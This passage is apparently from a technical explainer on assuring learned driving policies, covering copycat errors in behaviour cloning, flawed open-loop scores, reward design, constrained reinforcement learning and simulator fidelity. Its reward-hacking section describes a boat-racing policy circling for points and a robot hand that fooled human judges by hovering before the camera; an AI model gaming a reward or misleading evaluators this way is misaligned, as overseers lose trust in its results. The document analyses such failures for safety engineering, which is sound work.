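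For the harder case, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough, provided that the expert can recover from it. The recordings then show how to correct small deviations, and the policy doesn't have to drive during data collection. A team could do this on a test track by disturbing the steering slightly while a person drives.

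Each of these theorems covers the best or worst case under stated assumptions, so none predicts how a particular car will behave. But they are a further reason to check that the dataset gives the model the information the driver used and that the recordings include recoveries.

### Copying the driver's last action

A policy can also match the driver's actions for the wrong reason. In an example from de Haan and colleagues, the camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. But when the policy is driving, the light stays off until something applies the brake, so the policy does not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is masked during training, the same network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well. This error is called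 causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies the driver's action for the cause of that action.

The driver's previous action is much harder to mask than a dashboard light, because a few successive images show whether the car is already slowing down. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. A copycat policy repeats the previous action, since drivers mostly do the same thing from one tenth of a second to the next.

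*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car at a red light. If the wait lasts 30 seconds, a copycat policy, which repeats the driver's previous action, is wrong at only one of 300 decisions, when the light turns green and the driver moves off. If that mistake has a squared error of 1, the copycat's average loss is 0.0033. A policy that responds correctly to the light but is off by 0.06 at every decision has an average loss of 0.0036, so training favors the copycat. On the road, the copycat has no driver's action to repeat, so it repeats its own and never moves. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes how a copycat approaching a pedestrian keeps going and brakes late or not at all.

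Wen and colleagues measured the effect in the CARLA simulator, using 100 hours of driving by a program with access to the simulator's internal state. One kind of policy received the car's speed and the current image, and the other also received the previous six images. They trained each kind three times and ran every policy three times through 100 test drives in dense traffic.

| Training method | Drives completed, speed provided | Drives completed, speed withheld |
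|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and past images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Past images, with DAgger (120,000 expert queries) | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Past images, with extra weight where a copycat fails | 43.4% | 36.8% |

With the speed provided, adding past images made the policy worse. It matched the expert better on ordinary frames, but worse where the expert's action changed. The gap of about ten points is not conclusive, because the results for the single-image policy had a standard deviation of almost nine points. The second column, without the speed, is stronger evidence. There the policy needs past images to judge motion, and they help, but they help much more when training gives extra weight to the moments when the expert changes its action. The dataset already included noise injected during recording to reduce compounding error, but this had not removed the copycat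 problem.

Developers still design around the problem. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study at NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues gave their model no past images. It did receive the car's current speed and acceleration, though, and acceleration can reveal that the driver is already braking.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an openly published training method that instead delays the inputs a policy can use as shortcuts. The network first learns to recognise roads and road users from images, without the car's speed as an input. The second stage adds the speed and teaches the network to drive. Only the third stage adds target points, which mark the intended route and can become a shortcut if the policy steers towards them without checking the road. This stage hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples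 contain none. The policy receives the current image and one from a second earlier, which gives it some information about motion without a long history to copy.

### When the more dangerous plan gets the better score

An open-loop test can miss both compounding error and the copycat problem, because the policy always plans from the recorded driver's position, even if its own earlier plans would have taken the car elsewhere. The usual score for such a test is average displacement error, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions at the same moments. This score also has a flaw of its own.

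KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the recorded car travels at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h, so it falls 8.33 metres further behind the recorded car every second. If the test compares positions every half-second for four seconds, the average gap, or displacement error, is $8.33 \times 2.25 = 18.75$ metres. A second plan keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, and its average error is 0.90 metres. The plan that leaves the road therefore has about one-twentieth the displacement error of the plan that stays in the lane.

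NAVSIM was designed to correct this by simulating the planned path for a few seconds and scoring its safety, progress and comfort. A simplified version of the score gives 0.70 to the slower plan and 0.00 to the swerve. However, the original NAVSIM is not a closed-loop test, because the policy cannot replan during the simulation.

A high NAVSIM score doesn't prove that a policy reacts to traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) at Bosch took a planner that scored 93.7 out of 100 with cameras and replaced its view of the current scene with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. This information could show that a street had a crossing, but not whether anyone was currently on it. After retraining, the planner scored 91.1. With neither cameras nor stored information, it scored 72.9.

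The planner without a view managed this partly by driving slowly where traffic was usually dense. It also knew the car's speed and acceleration at the start of each test, when the human driver had often already begun to brake. Löwens and colleagues found much larger drops on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. Their result means that the NAVSIM score cannot rule out that planners with cameras ignore traffic, though it does not show that they do.

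The older nuScenes benchmark has the same weakness. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input left the open-loop results almost unchanged. For their 2026 challenge, the NAVSIM developers have moved to AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that produces new camera images after each action.

### Does more data help?

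In the largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As they increased the computing power for training, the loss fell along a power law and results in closed-loop simulation improved. They conclude that open-loop measures can guide development. This is easier to accept for one family of models trained in the same way than for comparisons between planners that may rely on different shortcuts. Model size and data also grew together, so the result does not isolate the effect of more recordings.

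Naumann and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 16 to 8,192 hours and kept the training and test regions geographically separate. In open-loop tests, the larger of their two networks gained more from additional data when data was already plentiful. They also measured the mean distance between failures in a closed-loop simulator, because they considered this a much closer measure of real driving ability. The mix of conditions was nearly the same at every dataset size, with about 9% of the driving at night and 92% of it lane keeping. Doubling such a dataset doubles the number of night-time passes, but the drivers still stay close to their usual path.

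Two other studies found that more data had limited benefit for closed-loop driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that as the amount of data increased, open-loop error followed a power law, but closed-loop performance did not keep improving. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), behaviour cloning's closed-loop results, including collisions and leaving the road, improved with more data but approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

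These findings can both be true, because returns diminish under a power law. If failures were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1 (an invented exponent), doubling the data would remove about 7% of them, and halving them would take 1,024 times as much data. Even a large dataset can also miss rare events. At the rate assumed earlier for the pedestrian behind the van, there is about a 41% chance that the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's dataset would contain no such event.

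### What the audit has to add

A policy can drive into states that its training dataset does not contain, even if the dataset meets every requirement on relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The team cannot find these states by inspecting the recordings alone, because they depend on the policy, and retraining can change them. So after training, the team also has to let the policy drive in closed loop, log the states it reaches and look for those that are far from any demonstration.

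Wen and colleagues did something similar in CARLA. Because their expert was a program, they could compute what it would have done in every situation their policies reached. In those situations, the average squared error was 0.11 for the ordinary policy with past images and 0.07 for the policy trained with extra weight on changes of action. A team with human demonstrations could ask experienced drivers to label a sample of the situations its policy reaches.

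In the parked van example, testers could start the car 30 or 60 cm off its usual line, or 10 km/h too fast, and check whether the policy corrects the error before the car reaches the van. If it doesn't, the team knows which recoveries to record. These tests need a track or a simulator, so even a policy trained only on recordings may need a trustworthy simulator for its safety case.

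## What must be shown about the environment in which a policy learns by trial and error?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns how to pass a parked van at night entirely from its learning environment. If nobody in the simulator steps out from behind a van, the policy will learn to pass at 50 km/h, because slowing down makes the trip longer and never prevents a crash. The safety requirement, as in the dataset analysis, is a speed of at most 30 km/h wherever a pedestrian could appear 12 metres ahead. The analysts must use it to derive requirements on the environment.

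A learning environment has several parts, and a fault in any of them can teach the policy to pass the van too fast.

| Part | What it determines | How it could fail in the case of the van |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model | How the car responds to steering and braking | The brakes act instantly at 9 m/s², even in rain, so the car can stop from 50 km/h in 11 metres |
| Sensors | What the policy observes | The policy receives the position of every pedestrian, including hidden ones |
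| Other road users | How people and vehicles move and react | Pedestrians always wait for the car to pass |
| Scenarios | How each simulated drive, or episode, begins and what happens in it | No episode has a parked van at night |
| Episode rules | The time step, the time limit and what ends an episode | Episodes end as the car draws level with the van, before anyone appears |
| Reward | Which outcomes score well | The penalty for braking outweighs the risk of a collision |

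### Plans instead of datasets

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues already warned that a simulator used as a source of data might need its own assurance process. Developers also have to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues extend this concern from supplementary data to a policy's whole training. They keep the six stages of AMLAS and make their main changes in the third, data management, where they apply the four data properties to the simulator:

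- Accuracy: the simulator must reproduce real-world dynamics, such as a car's stopping distance on a wet street.
- Completeness: it must adequately cover the operating environment, including narrow streets, night-time and parked vans.
- Relevance: the simulated inputs must mirror those of the deployed system, so a van has to hide a pedestrian from the policy.
- Balance: the training plan must encourage the policy to explore and, where appropriate, to revisit states, so that it passes many vans.

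Domain randomisation is a common way to widen coverage. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes it as heavily varying properties such as friction, mass, lighting and delay during training. It varies only the properties the engineers thought of, so it has the same weakness as a grid of conditions for a dataset.

Balance is easier to achieve in a simulator than in recordings. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) point out in *Position* that a simulator can return to any chosen state and sample several outcomes of the same action. A team can therefore start thousands of episodes two seconds before a pedestrian steps out, an event a fleet of real cars might record only once in 10 million km.

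However, as with the simulated cut-ins, changing how often an event happens also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Driving 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 2.4 seconds longer. Suppose the reward is −1 per second and −1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, and that slowing down always prevents the collision. Slowing down then earns more reward on average if someone steps out more than once in about 417 passes. If a pedestrian steps out in one of every 20 simulated passes, the policy learns to slow down. At a realistic frequency of, say, one in a million, driving at 50 km/h would earn more under the same reward.

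Because an RL policy generates its experience as it learns, AMLAS-RL replaces the three datasets of AMLAS with three plans. The training plan includes the choice of simulator, how episodes run and end, and how the team will track progress. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained policy. An independent team prepares the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, as with the verification data in AMLAS.

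A plan sets which situations the simulator offers, but the policy's own behaviour affects which of them it encounters. A policy that learns early on to stop well short of every van will never practise passing one, even if every episode contains a van. The team can catch this by logging the training and counting completed passes afterwards, much as it would count examples in a dataset.

### A delivery vehicle as a worked example

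Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle are in the way, and all positions are random. The policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

The safety requirements apply to whole missions because it is hard to judge whether a single turn of the wheels is safe without knowing what follows. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The 20-timestep limit comes from a hazard study, which found that about that much exposure could put the goods at substantial risk.

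The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 random missions. The verification team then ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, which a program called PRISM checked against the requirements.

| Requirement | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near obstacle | Model checking |
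|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Timesteps in unsafe zones: at most 20 (average shown) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy satisfies all three requirements from random starts but fails two of them near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The targeted test was worthwhile because the policy would have passed if it had been tested only from random starts.

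The passes are weaker than they look, though. For 60.2% in 1,000 trials, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.602 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.602 \times 0.398}{1000}} = 0.602 \pm 0.030$$

or roughly 57% to 63%. The true success rate could easily be below 60%. The failure near the obstacle is no firmer, because 57.6% of 250 trials gives an interval of about 51% to 64%. More trials would help, and they are cheap in a simulator, but this policy is so close to the limit that it would take about 160,000 of them to confirm a true rate of 60.2%. A policy that succeeded 65% of the time would need only a few hundred.

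The collision result from the internal test is more convincing because its interval, about 6% to 9%, is below the limit. However, the 7.56% figure cannot be a simple count, since 7.56% of 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions. Near the obstacle, there were 19 collisions in 250 missions, so the true rate there could be above 10%.

The requirement limits the time spent in the unsafe zones to 20 timesteps in each mission, but the table gives only averages, which cannot show whether every mission met the limit. If the vehicle spent 5 timesteps in the zones in 80% of missions and 60 in the other 20%, the average would be 16, yet one mission in five would reach three times the limit. The team should have reported the share of missions above 20 timesteps. Model checking did not provide this information, because the property it checked was also an average.

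Formal checks also need review. In the printed formulas, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped, so the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results indicate that this is only a slip in the paper, but a model checker would evaluate such a formula without flagging the error.

All these figures come from Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator in which the policy trained. Imrie and colleagues state that it can "perfectly" capture the vehicle's dynamics and its environment. This simplification is reasonable for illustrating a procedure, but it assumes accuracy and relevance, which are the hardest properties to establish for a road car. A policy that exploits an error in the simulator would pass all these tests. Imrie and colleagues plan to extend the example to a physical robot that trains in simulation first.

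### Searching for conditions that training left out

The verification team had to guess that starting near the obstacle would be difficult. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, make the search for such conditions more systematic by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method. They divide a task into phases and ask how the policy could cause danger in each phase by omitting an action, taking an unnecessary one, acting at the wrong time, or acting with the wrong strength or duration. Then they disturb the simulation with wind, sensor noise or delays to see which of these errors occur.

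Senczyszyn and colleagues applied the method to a simulated delivery drone that has to fly around a tree. The drone succeeded in all 20 runs without wind, in 95% of runs in a light wind of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. Even without wind, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The analysis therefore exposed two faults in the learning environment: training had included too little wind, and the reward did not do enough to keep the drone away from the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

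The conclusion that the original policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s is hard to accept. The policy failed one of 20 runs at that wind speed, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%. The method is better at finding gaps than at showing that none remain. Like AMLAS-RL, it also assumes that the simulator is faithful.

### When the reward pays for the wrong behaviour

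In AMLAS-RL, developers write the reward in the fourth stage, after they complete the data requirements. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that this order is awkward, because the reward influences which states the policy explores and therefore the properties of the data. A policy penalised heavily for collisions may keep so far from parked vans that it learns little about passing them. An audit of the simulator should therefore cover the reward too.

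*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a case of reward hacking, in which a policy found an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course. A policy trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. With a different layout of targets, the same reward might have produced a policy that raced properly, so the paper concludes that a reward cannot be analysed separately from its environment.

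*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, meaning the quantity the designers care about. By this definition, most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

The delivery vehicle's reward avoids the boat's problem. At each timestep it pays a factor $\beta$ times the reduction in distance to the goal. If $D_0$ is the distance at the start and $D_T$ the distance at the end, the payments add up (without discounting) to

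$$\beta(D_0 - D_1) + \beta(D_1 - D_2) + \dots + \beta(D_{T-1} - D_T) = \beta(D_0 - D_T)$$

A vehicle that drives in a circle loses on the way out whatever it gains on the way back, so circling earns nothing.

The penalties fit the safety requirements less well. Each timestep in an unsafe zone subtracts 0.1 points and a collision subtracts 10. The penalty per timestep doesn't increase at the 20-timestep limit, so spending 16 timesteps there in every mission brings the same average penalty as the dangerous mixture of 5 and 60. The reward also has no term for energy, and training episodes could last 500 timesteps, twice as long as the energy supply. This may explain why about 32% of missions in the internal test ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, which means the vehicle must have run out of energy. The successful missions had 161 units left on average, so they took only about 89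 timesteps. The vehicle apparently either arrived quickly or got stuck, and the reward provided little incentive to get unstuck.

Rewards in driving research have similar weaknesses. A review of work with the CARLA simulator by Delavari and colleagues lists a small bonus for every timestep without a collision, which a parked car also earns, and a penalty for braking, which discourages slowing down for the van. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications and found that at least 13 rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, rather than the outcomes of good driving. One, for example, penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning. Some forms provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped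 rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had this guarantee.

### How many crashes would a reward tolerate?

Knox and colleagues also devised a way to calculate the crash rate that a reward tolerates, before anyone trains a policy with it. They compare the total reward $G$ for three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. They then look for the probability of success $p$ at which attempting the drive scores the same on average as staying put:

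$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of their examples is a reward for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres in 4 seconds, which is 20 steps, and that an idle car runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three totals are

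$$G_{\text{success}} = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad G_{\text{crash}} = -10 - 0.1 = -10.1, \qquad G_{\text{idle}} = -1$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

A policy can crash in up to 16.5% of attempts, or as often as once every 0.11 km, and still score at least as well as one that refuses to drive.

By the same formula, a penalty of $C$ points per collision gives a tolerated crash rate of $1.8/(C + 0.9)$. To lower that rate to one in a million crossings, which is still a collision every 20,000 km, $C$ has to be about 1.8 million.

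The time limit also affects the tolerated crash rate. The original study allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the view was blocked, so an idle car loses 3 points there instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the tolerated crash rate rises from 16.5% to 35%, even though the reward is the same.

Of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could make the comparison, seven gave a higher total to the drive that ends in a crash than to staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The reward published with the CARLA simulator gives 1 point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, which is offset by 0.02 millimetres of progress. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving with a collision roughly every kilometre scored as well as staying parked. They roughly estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk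 American drivers aged 16 and 17.

The calculation doesn't predict how often a trained policy will crash. Avoiding a collision still scores better than having one, so a policy may become much safer than its reward requires. But where safety conflicts with speed, a reward like this does little to favor safety during training. The nine rewards also come from academic papers published from 2017 to 2020, and companies may use better ones. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in research on automated driving.

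Large penalties can also hinder training, because a policy that crashes constantly at the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the policy improves. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. This can fit the reward to one simulator and one learning algorithm, with unknown effects elsewhere.

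Another approach is to correct the reward with human judgements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a hand-written reward and asks people to compare drives by the resulting policy with drives by a reference policy. It then changes the reward only where it was wrongly high. The result depends on what the judges can see. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the judges think it was holding the object.

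### Setting a limit on crashes

With a single reward, engineers have to decide how many seconds of delay are worth one collision. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by measuring safety separately. In the standard form, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \ell$$

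where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $\ell$ the limit. For the delivery vehicle, a collision could have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. Setting $\ell = 0.1$ would then express the collision requirement directly.

The most common method, as *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) explains, combines the two quantities into

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - \ell)$$

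The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a self-adjusting penalty, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it once the policy is within the limit.

The limit still applies to an average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a limit bounds the cumulative cost over a whole drive and does not guarantee safety in every state. If the cost were the number of timesteps the delivery vehicle spent in unsafe zones, and the limit were 20, the mixture of 5 and 60 would satisfy it. A better cost would be 1 for each mission with more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and 0 for the rest, with the limit set to the share of missions the team can accept going over 20.

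Averages can also hide dangerous situations. If 5% of missions start near the obstacle and all of those end in a collision, the overall collision rate may still be below 10%. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, which replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state, so training can penalise risk more heavily near the obstacle. This relies on an estimate of future cost from each state, which may be poor in states the policy has rarely visited.

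Discounting can weaken the limit further. If the cost has a discount factor of 0.99 per timestep, a collision at timestep 240 counts as only 0.09, so a vehicle that crashed at that point in every mission would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

Very low limits are also difficult to enforce because most training batches contain no collisions. Suppose the limit is one collision per million drives and the policy's true rate is ten times that. A batch of 1,000 simulated drives will contain no collision 99% of the time, so training will usually lower the multiplier when it should raise it. The team has to oversample dangerous situations and then convert the result back into a rate for ordinary driving.

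A policy that meets a well-chosen limit in simulation can still exceed it on the road. Tangri and Calliess test for this using recorded real-world drives by an older policy already known to be safe. They reweight each drive by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. From the reweighted drives they calculate an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost, and approve the policy only if the bound is within the limit. The simulator's quality affects how much real data the test needs, but not whether the guarantee is valid.

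One requirement of the guarantee is a known cap on the weights, which can grow quickly. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of ten successive steps, that drive gets a weight of 1,024. The test also cannot assess manoeuvres that the old policy never makes. A company with no safe policy on the road yet could not simply use its human drivers instead, because calculating the weights requires the exact probability of each recorded action.

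## How is a driving simulator's faithfulness measured?

Imrie and colleagues could assume that their simulator captured the delivery vehicle perfectly, but a team with a road car has to check its simulator against real measurements. No single number is enough to measure faithfulness, because each part of a simulator can be wrong independently of the others. For example, the images may show the reflections on a wet street correctly while the simulated car brakes as if the road were dry.

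Engineers measure a simulator's fidelity one aspect at a time, such as stopping distance in rain. Approval rules use the broader term "credibility", which means justified confidence in the simulator's results for a stated purpose.

### Comparing each part with the real world

To check a simulator's vehicle dynamics, engineers compare the simulated car's stopping distance and steering response with those of an instrumented car on a test track. Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, matched the simulator to their test car's largest steering angle and the delay before a steering command takes effect. If a simulator leaves out a delay of 0.2 seconds, the real car will start every turn 1.7 metres late at 30 km/h. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, found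 that their simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill gradient accurately.

To check a simulated camera, engineers place it where a real camera took a picture and compare the images. They can also run a detector on the simulated images and count how many of the vehicles it finds, which is closer to what a policy needs. The two checks can disagree about which change does more harm. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates camera images for a driving simulator. It measures visual quality with Fréchet video distance (FVD), where lower is better. A faster image decoder made the FVD 83% worse but lowered the vehicle detection score by only 6%. One stage of training made the FVD 18% worse but lowered the detection score by 42%, though later training reversed that drop.

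Generated images also tend to get worse during a drive. In 20-second simulations, the FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even with the better of two training methods. A pedestrian who steps out late in the simulation therefore appears in worse images than one who steps out early.

Researchers compare a simulator's other road users with recorded traffic, and the simplest simulated traffic replays those recordings. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay makes other drivers seem too aggressive, because they keep to their recorded paths even when the policy's car is in the way. Traffic that follows simple rules tends to be too accommodating, which can teach a policy not to brake, as in the simulated cut-ins.

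How often each scenario occurs needs a separate check. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) lists being statistically representative of the real world among the requirements for a simulation. The reason is clear from the way a team would calculate a failure rate for the road:

$$\text{failures per km} = p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + \dots + p_K f_K$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first type of scenario occurs per kilometre of real driving, and $f_1$ is the share of those scenarios that the policy fails in simulation. The simulator supplies only the $f$ values. For example, Fremont and colleagues made a simulated pedestrian hesitate for a random time between one and three seconds, with every value equally likely. This is a sensible way to search for failures, but the 2% of simulated drives that were unsafe does not estimate how often the car would fail on a real street.

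The $p$ values are uncertain for rare events. If a fleet has recorded three pedestrians stepping out at dangerously short range in 30 million km, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one per 48 million km to one per 3.4 million km. Even if the simulator's $f$ values were perfect, the risk from this scenario would be uncertain by a factor of 14.

### Three questions about the whole simulator

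Checking the parts separately does not show how their errors combine when a policy drives. Tests of the whole simulator address three different questions:

1. Does the simulator look like the recordings?
2. Does the same policy act the same way in simulation and on the road?
3. Does simulation predict which policies or scenarios will fail in reality?

For safety, predicting failures matters most. A simulator with crude graphics is still useful if the policy hits pedestrians there in the same situations as on the road, because engineers can find those situations and fix the policy. But if the simulated car always stops in time and the real one does not, the team will approve a dangerous car, however realistic the images are. Missing a real failure can get people killed, so it is worse than a false alarm, which wastes time and may make the policy too cautious.

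Predicting which of two policies is better is easier than predicting how often either will fail. Robotics researchers test the ranking directly. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses the correlation between simulated and real results, and the average of each policy's worst ranking error. *DREAM* (2026) tested three robot-arm policies on two tasks, both in reality and in a reconstructed simulation. The simulated ranking was correct for both tasks, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. With only three policies, a random ranking would be correct for both tasks once in 36 times. A car maker could use such a simulator to choose the better policy, but not to confirm that the policy meets a collision limit, unless it knew that the simulator always overestimated the collision rate.

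Engineers still need to compare the simulated car's behaviour with the real car's because real failures are rare. If a car has one collision per million km, nobody can collect enough collisions to check the simulator's predictions directly. Ordinary drives are plentiful, and a difference in behaviour can help engineers find the faulty part of the simulator.

### The first tests on a track and on the road

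Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to recognise its surroundings. A drive counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The team ran 1,294 simulated drives, then chose seven and repeated them on the real track with a pedestrian dummy.

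| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

The simulation was useful for finding dangerous cases, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the same percentages held for 1,000 drives, of which 20 were unsafe in simulation and 980 were safe. About 13 of the unsafe drives and 65 of the safe ones would be unsafe on the track, so most of the real failures would be among the drives that had passed in simulation.

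The figure of 65 is probably too high. Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose three of the five safe cases from near the edge of failure, and the one unsafe run was a repeat of one of these. The car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. All five runs of the two clearly safe cases were safe, but five successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

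Some of the differences came from the track equipment, because a person had to trigger the dummy by hand. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues entered the measured timings from four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five more times. They compared the paths at the moment they differed most, on a scale where 1 means a difference of one metre or one second. The simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeats of the same simulation differed by 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

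The real car also behaved differently from run to run. In five track runs of one case, its smallest distance from the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A fair comparison needs repeated runs both in simulation and on the track, because the variation between real runs limits how closely a simulator can be expected to match any one of them.

A year earlier, Osiński and colleagues had used reinforcement learning in CARLA to train ten driving policies, most of which controlled the steering directly. They tested the policies on real roads in more than 400 drives, on nine routes with a total length of about 2.5 km, and measured the share of the distance that the car covered without the safety driver taking over. Among the policies that drove decently, the simulated scores predicted the real ones poorly. Those are the policies a developer needs to compare, because nobody would deploy the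 bad ones. The simulator also had no moving traffic, so its scores could not reflect some of the causes of takeovers.

Two of the failures had different causes. Early policies did not respond to single lines in real footage because they had trained only on maps with double lines on the road. The other failure came from rewarding the policy for following straight lines between checkpoints, because one of these lines crossed a kerb. The real car made the same mistake at that bend, so the simulator had predicted the failure correctly, but nobody noticed until the road test.

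Osiński and colleagues also randomised the steering response and delays in the simulator. The resulting policies did poorly on the road, perhaps because the variations did not match the real car. Randomisation is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring the car's steering response and delays.

### Simulators rebuilt from recordings

Those simulators rendered their scenes from 3D models, as video games do. Neural simulators reconstruct a scene from recordings, so the policy receives images much more like a real camera's. A recorded drive can also provide the real-world data for a test that compares matching real and simulated drives.

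Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, ran such a test at NVIDIA, with a simulator that NVIDIA has since identified as AlpaSim. They simulated 138 real drives at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, all with the same policy. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both quantities they compared, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

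They then used extra simulated scenes to improve the estimate of real performance:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G_{\text{extra}} - \bar G_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar F$ is the average over the real drives, $\bar G_{\text{paired}}$ is the simulated average for the same drives, and $\bar G_{\text{extra}}$ is the simulated average for scenes with no matching real drive. The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the correction and depends on how closely simulated and real values are related. At intersections, the average nearest distance in the real drives was 10.56 metres. The 781 extra scenes had shorter simulated distances on average than the paired ones, which lowered the estimate to 9.59 metres. The variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, so the same precision without the simulator would have required 807 real drives instead of 138.

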